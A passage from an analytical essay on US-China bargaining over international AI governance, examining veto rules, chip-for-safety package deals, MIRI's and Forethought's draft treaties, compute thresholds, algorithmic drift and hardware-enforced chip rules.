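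Several facts support the broader reading. Trump's sentence went on to reject "anything to control or stifle" AI, which could include rules that Washington had approved. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel, which cannot restrict anyone. It already has a veto in the Security Council, so if it wanted only the power to block, it could have proposed an agency under the Council's authority, but there is little sign that it has.

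A veto also does not by itself satisfy the participation constraint. If Trump meant what he wrote in September, the status quo was his ideal point. An agency with an American veto could at best preserve the status quo, and he would have to accept its inspectors.

Washington keeps entering arrangements in which nobody can outvote it, which supports the narrower reading. It set up the two economic boards with China in May and agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel in September. On 15 November it signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Trump announced the guardrails as something for "the two of us", and Frudd reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".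 He said this within days of condemning globalist regulation. The simplest explanation for both statements is that he objects to rules that other governments could impose on him.

The narrower reading fits this record better, but none of these arrangements has inspectors or a rule that binds an American AI company. A veto therefore looks necessary to bring this administration into an agency, but there is no evidence yet that it would be enough. Offering the United States an agency with an American veto and powers of inspection would test this, but no government appears to have done so.

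Within eight weeks, Trump also moved from leaving AI alone to supporting joint guardrails. NPR reported that he was under pressure from a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. This fits Ganghof's argument that new beliefs can move an ideal point, though Trump may equally have wanted an achievement to announce after the trip.

China says it wants AI oversight through the UN, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. The same document opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a reference to export controls. China thus presents safety and access to technology as parts of one program. It has no veto in the General Assembly, but it needs one less than the United States does because it can usually find many allies among developing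 countries. The two governments therefore disagree about the forum at least as much as about the voting rule. An agency in which both held a veto could be inside the UN, as China would prefer, or outside it, which Washington might accept more easily.

### Which trades could help both sides

The United States can restrict chip exports, and China can restrict mineral exports, without the other's consent, but either can veto an agreement on incident warnings or military AI. Each therefore controls something the other wants, which is the usual basis for a package deal.

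On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers overseas data centers, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power on chips they could not import. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. Chinese companies can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, under license. The rule moved the status quo on access closer to the American ideal point, so China would now have to offer more to get it changed.

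The table gives invented values for five changes that the governments could make. A positive number is a gain compared with current policy.

| Change | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed warnings of serious AI incidents | +1 | +1 |
| Tariff cuts and a longer truce | +1 | +2 |
| Written, checkable rule on human control of military decisions | +2 | −1 |
| Secure supply of Chinese minerals | +3 | −2 |
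| Wide access to advanced chips, including rented ones | −4 | +4 |

The numbers are based on the assumptions that Chinese exporters gain somewhat more from lower tariffs, that China's military would resent inspection more than the US military would, and that China gains as much from chips as the United States loses. The value of each package is the sum of its numbers.

| Package | United States | China | Result |
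|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Military rule | +2 | −1 | China refuses |
| Military rule and tariff cuts | +3 | +1 | Depends on the threat to withhold tariff cuts |
| Military rule and chips | −2 | +3 | United States refuses |
| Minerals and chips | −1 | +2 | United States refuses |
| Military rule, minerals and chips | +1 | +1 | Both accept |

Incident warnings don't need to be linked to other issues, because both sides gain from them directly. A deal can include chips only if China makes more than one concession in return. In the last package, the United States gains if it loses less than 5 by giving up its chip restrictions, and China gains if access to the chips is worth more than 3 to it.

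The package of tariff cuts and a military rule leaves both sides better off than now, but China would prefer the tariff cuts alone. It accepts the military rule only if it believes that Washington would otherwise withhold the cuts. This kind of linkage is more a threat than an exchange, and China may not believe the threat because Washington also wants the cuts.

Chip access can also be partial. Suppose a limited allowance left the United States 1.5 worse off and China 2 better off. Combined with the military rule alone, it would leave the United States 0.5 better off and China 1 better off. Trump has said he wants to sell China only "older chips", which would be a limit of this kind. But Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If China doesn't much want the chips Washington is willing to sell, Washington will get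 very little in return for offering them.

### Why chips and safety have stayed apart

The two governments have already made one package deal that covered both US export restrictions and Chinese minerals. Under the trade truce of November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended new controls on rare earths and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension of that ban was due to end in late November 2026, and China threatened countermeasures after the new chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

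AI safety has stayed outside any package deal. The September announcement covered tariffs, coal, minerals and the incident channel, but neither government described the channel as a concession in return for any of the other items. The official accounts of the three summits mention no offer of chips for safety commitments.

The main reason appears to be that Washington regards its lead in AI as a safety measure. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, selling chips in return for a safety promise would weaken one protection to gain another. Bessent also insisted that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, a separation that would help the understanding survive a dispute over chips.

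The division of work within the American government may also make a package deal harder. Bessent led the preparatory talks on the incident channel, and according to NPR he is more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favors selling it chips. Bessent is thus the official best placed to propose a trade of chips for safety, but he is also one of the least likely to want it.

Negotiators also turn to easier subjects first. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could build trust. He may be right, but each easy agreement the governments complete separately leaves them less to offer in a later package.

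### The risks of tying safety to chips

Linkage can let a dispute over one issue halt cooperation on another. In August 2022 China canceled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island.

Tying an incident channel to a chip deal could make the channel less likely to last. Suppose the channel alone has a 90 percent chance of surviving any given year, and the chance of a year without a serious break over chips is 70 percent. If the two are independent, a channel that depends on the chip deal has a 63 percent chance (0.9 × 0.7) of surviving the year. Over two years, its chance is about 40 percent, compared with 81 percent for a separate channel. Linkage would then have to make the channel much more useful to be worthwhile.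 However, this calculation leaves out the possibility that a government would be slower to break a larger agreement because it would lose more.

The Shenzhen meeting is evidence for keeping AI safety talks separate from chip controls. China objected strongly to the new chip rule, yet three days later Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. If the two governments had formally linked the two subjects, China would have had a reason to suspend the AI dialogue in protest.

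A harder objection is that no Chinese concession may be worth as much to Washington as its lead. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this literally, the loss from selling advanced chips is far greater than 5 in the example, and no package under discussion could make up for it. American policy is less absolute than the slogan, since the government still licenses the H200 and Trump has pointed out that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy them. But the policy suggests that Washington would offer only limited access to chips in a deal.

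Rented computing power is also better to trade than chips for a promise that China could break. The United States cannot recall a chip that has reached China if China later stops reporting incidents or breaks a rule on military AI, but it can cut off rented computing power in an overseas data center within days. This would work much like the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The rule of 16 November restricted this form of access. Washington would still bear some risk, because it could not take back a model that a Chinese company had already trained on the rented chips.

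Both governments must also believe that a deal will last. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats, who made gains in the midterm elections, were likely to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January. China would be wise to discount any American promise on chips that Congress might overturn. It could demand more in return or hold back its own concessions until the chips arrive.

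If an AI agency's charter covered only safety, the United States and China would have few concessions to exchange within it, and each could veto a stricter limit without giving up anything else. If it also covered access to computing power, they would have more to trade, but a dispute over chips could stop the safety work. The charter could reduce that danger by making incident warnings a separate duty that continues whatever happens to the rest, and by granting access to rented computing power only while inspectors confirm that the user's government is keeping its commitments.

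## Draft AI agreements: who would hold a veto and how fast the rules could change

The United States and China have published no draft treaty on AI, but researchers outside government have written detailed ones. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting development of such AI until governments know how to do it safely. They accept that the political will does not exist today, but their text is useful because it gives the United States and China a veto each and is specific enough to show what would happen if either used it.

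### An executive council of two

Article III of the November 2025 draft creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a director-general. The Council acts only by consensus, and each of the two states can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the two Council members agree on it.

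The central rule in Article IV is a compute threshold, which limits how many arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model at the end of 2024, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

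Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council keeps the agreement flexible and that consensus protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Both points are sound, but consensus also makes the limits harder to tighten. The table sorts the main decisions by their default outcome.

| Decision | What it needs | If the two states disagree | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the 10^24 FLOP ban | Technical body, with no veto | The number stays | Keeps the ban as it is |
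| Start a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start | Adds a restriction |
| Permit a new training technique | Technical body, with no veto | The old list stays | Keeps a restriction |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to another member | Council consensus | No sale | Keeps a restriction |
| Continue an emergency change beyond 30 days | Council consensus | The old rule returns | Removes a restriction |
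| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | Technical body, with no veto | The run continues | Removes a restriction |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Council consensus | No inspection | Removes a check |
| Find that a member broke the rules | Council consensus | No finding | Removes a penalty |

The approval requirement for training runs is the strongest restriction. Inspectors from either China or the United States can stop a run in any member country, so each state could halt all of the other's runs above 10^22 FLOP. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore stop a large part of both countries' AI research. The threat of retaliation gives both a reason for restraint. A company in France or India would face the same two vetoes, but its government would have no veto to use in return.

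Under the emergency power, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP limit, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if he thinks that delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both states approve it. Disagreement between governments would therefore undo his decision, whereas it protected the European Court's rulings.

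Article III does not specify whether he could issue the same change again when it lapses. If he could, a tighter limit might last for months over one state's objection. Dismissing him also takes consensus, so the other state could keep him in office at least until his four-year term ended. He would then need both states' votes for a second term.

### Inspections and the use of force

Under Article X, any party that suspects another of hiding chips or training a forbidden model may request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own territory, and the power would work mainly against other states.

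Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but the treaty has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both states objected, so neither could block an inspection of itself alone. The draft may omit the rule because both states might refuse to join on those terms.

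Other provisions partly close the gap. Members accept continuous monitoring at every data center they have declared. The United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both countries. The veto on inspections therefore matters most for undeclared sites, where a government would put a secret project.

Article XII also lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence. The member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the facility by military force. It should normally try sanctions and other measures first, but it does not need the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and either great power could block a finding against itself.

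In Voeten's model, a state that can act alone may win an agreement that others would otherwise veto. The same could happen here, because a government that feared a strike on a suspected site might prefer to admit inspectors. But misjudgment would be far more dangerous than in his examples, since both states have nuclear weapons. Under the draft, an inspection is the mildest response to a suspicion but the easiest to block, while one government can decide on its own to attack.

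### The earlier draft and its council of fifteen

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. Under this draft, an International Superintelligence Agency would have a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have guaranteed seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

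The council could approve an inspection or change the FLOP limit by majority vote. It would first seek consensus on a technical change, but would vote if it had not reached consensus after 24 hours. Only ten members need to be present, so six votes could be enough. Appointing or dismissing the director-general would take two thirds. Again, an emergency change would lapse after thirty days, but a majority could make it permanent, so no single state could end it.

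Under the November draft, a training run cannot start until two rival governments have both signed. The September draft instead lets runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP start if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, so it can avoid approving a run by accident, but only if it acts.

Amendments are the exception to majority rule in the September draft. Every party must accept a change to the articles or the voting procedures. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes by tacit acceptance unless any party rejects it within ninety days. The November draft reverses this as well, because two states can amend the whole agreement without the others' consent. Under the September draft, technical limits could change quickly but institutions could hardly ever change, while the November draft requires the consent of the same two states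 for both.

The September design would make it easier to correct a limit but harder to recruit the United States and China, whose companies it would restrict. Eight members could tighten the ban over the objections of both countries, which would have two votes between them. A White House that opposed an advisory UN panel would be very unlikely to accept that. In Maggi and Morelli's model, an outvoted state might also ignore the decision. The United States and China could withhold inspectors and information, and the agency could do little to compel them.

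### Adding a third veto holder

Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the Council. France, the United Kingdom and Russia might claim the veto they have at the UN, and India or the EU could argue that their size entitles them to one. On the rough scores for strictness, authority and access from the discussion of state preferences, the United States scores 1, 1 and 1, and China scores 2, 3 and 3. A new veto holder is fully absorbed, meaning it makes the rules no harder to change, only if its ideal point lies on the straight line between these two.

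France scores 3, 2 and 2. The nearest point on the line from the United States to China is two thirds of the way along, at about 1.7, 2.3 and 2.3, which is 1.4 from France. The table gives this distance for each candidate, along with the candidate's response to three invented proposals that the United States and China would both accept.

- **First limit:** strictness rises from 0 to 1, while authority and access both stay at 1.
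- **Relaxation:** strictness falls from 3 to 1.5, while authority and access both stay at 2.
- **Tighter limits and chip controls:** strictness rises from 0 to 1.5 and access falls from 3 to 2, while authority stays at 2.

| Possible veto holder | Distance from the line | First limit | Relaxation | Tighter limits and chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.5 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
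| Russia | 1.0 | Accepts | Accepts | Vetoes |
| India | 1.0 | Accepts | Accepts | Vetoes |
| France | 1.4 | Accepts | Vetoes | Accepts |
| EU | 1.7 | Accepts | Vetoes | Accepts |

None of the five would block a modest first limit, because each wants one at least that strict. But if a limit later turned out to be too strict, perhaps because it caught harmless systems, France or the EU could prevent the others from relaxing it. Russia or India could reject a deal that restricted chips as well as training. A British veto would probably matter least, since the United Kingdom's position is close to the line.

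Absorption also depends on who already holds a veto. Russia and India have the same scores, so an Indian veto would add no obstacle once Russia had one. An EU veto could add more obstacles than the table shows. If the EU decided its position by unanimity, any one of its 27 governments could withhold the EU's consent, as Hungary did over aid to Ukraine.

The accuracy of these answers depends on the accuracy of the scores. Russia only narrowly vetoes the proposal in the last column, which would leave it 1.12 from its ideal instead of 1. It would accept if its score for strictness were 2 instead of 1. The pattern is more reliable than any single entry because it follows from Europe's preference for stricter limits and from Russia's and India's interest in access.

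A state without a seat might still join the November agreement because only parties could own or operate clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. A party that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters. India depends on foreign chips and would have strong reasons to sign, even if it resented a duopoly. Russia has less AI industry to lose, and its nuclear arsenal makes force against it very risky, so it is the most likely of the five to stay out.

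### How long a compute limit would stay out of date

A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year because developers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated a faster fall, by a factor of about six each year, but considered the estimate uncertain.

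Effective compute accounts for more efficient methods by counting how many operations the same result would have taken with the methods of a chosen base year. If methods have become 32 times as efficient since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of about 10^25.5. The treaty's fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more effective compute as methods improve.

Suppose that two veto holders want effective ceilings of 10^25 and 10^26, that the ceiling is now at 10^25.5, and that each state measures distance in powers of ten. The ceiling is between their ideal points, so no change can pass. It rises until it reaches 10^26, and only then does the looser holder want it lowered. If s is the present exponent, b the looser holder's preferred exponent and g the yearly growth in efficiency, the wait in months is

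12 × (b − s) / log₁₀ g.

With b = 26 and g = 6, this is 12 × 0.5 / 0.78, or about 8 months.

| Looser holder's preferred ceiling | Wait if efficiency grows 3x a year | Wait if efficiency grows 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10^27 | 38 months | 23 months |

The length of the deadlock depends on how far the present ceiling is from the looser veto holder's ideal point. Making the stricter veto holder even stricter would not lengthen it. Faster progress shortens the deadlock, but only because the limit weakens faster.

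Suppose the two states review the limit every month and efficiency grows sixfold a year. At the eighth monthly review the ceiling is at about 10^26.02, so the looser holder accepts nothing below 10^25.98. The first correction can therefore cut the FLOP figure by only about 8 percent, while the stricter holder wants a cut of more than 90 percent. Efficiency gains cancel the correction in about 18 days. From then on, monthly reviews can keep the ceiling close to 10^26 but no lower, so the looser holder gets its preferred limit without having to bargain for it.

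A sudden jump would be easier to correct than steady drift. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would raise the ceiling from 10^25.5 to about 10^26.4. The looser holder would then accept anything down to about 10^25.6, so the stricter one could win a cut of about 80 percent. Steady progress would move the ceiling far enough from the looser holder's ideal point to allow such a cut only if the two states rarely reviewed the limit.

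The states may also disagree about how fast efficiency is growing. Ten months into the example, a government that believes the sixfold figure puts the ceiling at 10^26.15 and thinks both sides should want a correction, while a government that believes the threefold figure puts it at 10^25.9 and refuses one. The technical body could shorten this delay by publishing an estimate that both states had agreed in advance to accept.

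The November draft tries to prevent drift by banning research that would make general AI systems much cheaper to train and by limiting runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A deadlock would keep new techniques off the list, which is a helpful default. If these provisions worked, the effective ceiling would rise slowly. But Scher and colleagues admit that some progress may be impossible to stop, and secret researchers would ignore the list. The example therefore applies most directly to an agreement that limits computation but not research.

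Negotiators who don't want to restrict research could index the limit instead. The charter would fix a ceiling on effective compute, and the technical body would lower the FLOP figure each quarter to match measured algorithmic progress. A veto would then preserve the ceiling and not just the FLOP figure. The best time to agree on this is at the founding, when the stricter state can still refuse to sign, because the looser state would later benefit from letting the ceiling rise.

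### Weighted voting on the Intelsat model

An agency could avoid the drift problem by leaving one state in charge. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Five of the nine proposed founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry.

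Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would have 15 percent in total. Countries that stopped training the most advanced models would receive 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

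The United States could veto any major decision and would control all the others. Any four of the other eight founders could also block a major decision, because six of the nine founders must agree. If countries voted all the shares, the nine founders together would have 67 percent of the vote, barely enough to pass a major decision without help from other members.

Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The project could change its threshold, and doing so is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do it alone, as soon as it wanted to. But the other members could do little if the United States preferred a lax limit.

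The proposal includes physical checks on American power. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. If technically possible, developers would encrypt the finished models so that opening them required the consent of two thirds of the founders. If one founder could use a switch alone, each would in effect hold a veto, and using it would end all work on the project's computers.

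The model is the satellite organization Intelsat in its early years. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the American share of the vote began at 60.1 percent and could not fall below 50.5 percent under the interim agreements. Members still made most decisions unanimously. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. The United States had accepted later renegotiation in exchange for a quick and favorable start.

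An AGI project might not repeat that concession. Forethought's draft treaty also calls for a new settlement, within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But the United States shared control of satellites largely to win influence abroad during the Cold War, and satellites didn't give it the power that AGI might. By the time of the renegotiation, the project could have made the other members' support much less valuable.

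China would almost certainly stay out. The plan invites it to join, but not as a founder, and it would have to submit its largest training runs to a project that Washington controlled. Even if it held all of the remaining 23 percent, it could not block a major decision alone. The Soviet Union was not part of the original Intelsat agreements and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small. A Chinese rival would be much stronger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

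### Rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes chips that could enforce an agreement themselves. Each chip would have a tamper-resistant processor that checked whether a computation obeyed the current rules. The processor would accept new rules only if the agreed approvers had digitally signed them, so a government could not change the rules by passing a law or ignoring a vote.

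In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign a change, so each one has a veto. Each set of rules expires, for example after three months, and the chips then lock unless they receive new rules or an extension. Expiry forces every user to install the latest rules, but it would also let one approver threaten to shut down the industry. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules.

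Requiring a majority doesn't help when there are only two approvers, because both must agree. If the United States and China were the only approvers, either could stop every chip by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough for an extension, either could keep an outdated rule in force, as in the drift example. With three approvers, two could extend the rules without the third, but they could also act together to extract concessions from it.

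The alternative is to accept any k signatures out of n. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state needs four votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block, since the others could otherwise adopt a rule that slowed the chips or models one country relied on. The United States and China would probably both stay out of a system that didn't give them enough votes to block, but giving them those votes would restore the two vetoes.

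A stricter baseline might make the choice less severe. When a chip's rules expired, it would fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as running approved models, instead of locking. A state that rejected a new rule could then continue ordinary work but not the most advanced research.

The baseline would also let the veto holders respond to drift sooner. Suppose the two holders again want ceilings of 10^25 and 10^26, but the rule lapses every three months to a baseline with an effective ceiling of 10^24. Both would then accept any new ceiling between 10^24 and 10^26. The stricter holder would propose 10^25 and the looser one 10^26, and either would pass, so they could reset the ceiling every quarter instead of waiting 8 or 13 months. But a state whose ideal is the baseline itself would never agree to anything looser.

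Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being unable to do advanced research indefinitely, and they consider a baseline very hard to build into early versions of the technology. A state that could make its own chips could leave gradually by producing ordinary ones. China, with its emerging chip industry, has this option to some extent. Smaller states without a veto could not leave as easily, but they might share one approver's seat as a bloc.

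Fear of catastrophe could persuade a state to join on terms it would otherwise refuse. Aarne and Petrie compare staying in an agreement with leaving first and racing to win. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to a government, winning is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. If the government defects first and no catastrophe occurs, it has a 75 percent chance of winning. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so it stays. If it thinks the chance is 2 percent, defecting is worth about 1.08, so it leaves. The two options are equal at about 6 percent, so one administration might accept a voting rule that the next would reject.

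### Rival bodies led by one power

OpenAI has proposed a body that the United States would lead and China would join. Whether China accepted would depend on what leadership meant. If the United States held a majority of the votes, China would have no more protection than under Forethought's plan and would probably stay out. If the United States held only the chair and the right to propose, and China had a veto, the United States would set the agenda and either country could block a decision.

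The right to propose could still be valuable. The United States appears to want looser limits than China does, so in the drift example it would be the veto holder that prefers 10^26. Whenever the effective ceiling rose above that level, the United States could propose exactly 10^26, and China would accept because the alternative was looser. The two states would correct the limit often, but always to the American figure. It would be easier to get the United States to join under this plan than under MIRI's, though the present administration might still refuse inspectors.

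China's World AI Cooperation Organization avoids a two-power veto because the United States is very unlikely to join. India has not joined either. Most members have no company that trains the largest models, so a strict compute limit would fall almost entirely on China. The organization is therefore better placed to share technology and training with developing countries than to restrict AI development.

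If the United States and China each led a separate body, each body could revise its rules without the other's consent. But neither could limit the other's laboratories, and a government that expects its rival to keep training larger models has little reason to restrict training at home. The two bodies would have to negotiate any common limit, and Washington and Beijing would again each have a veto.
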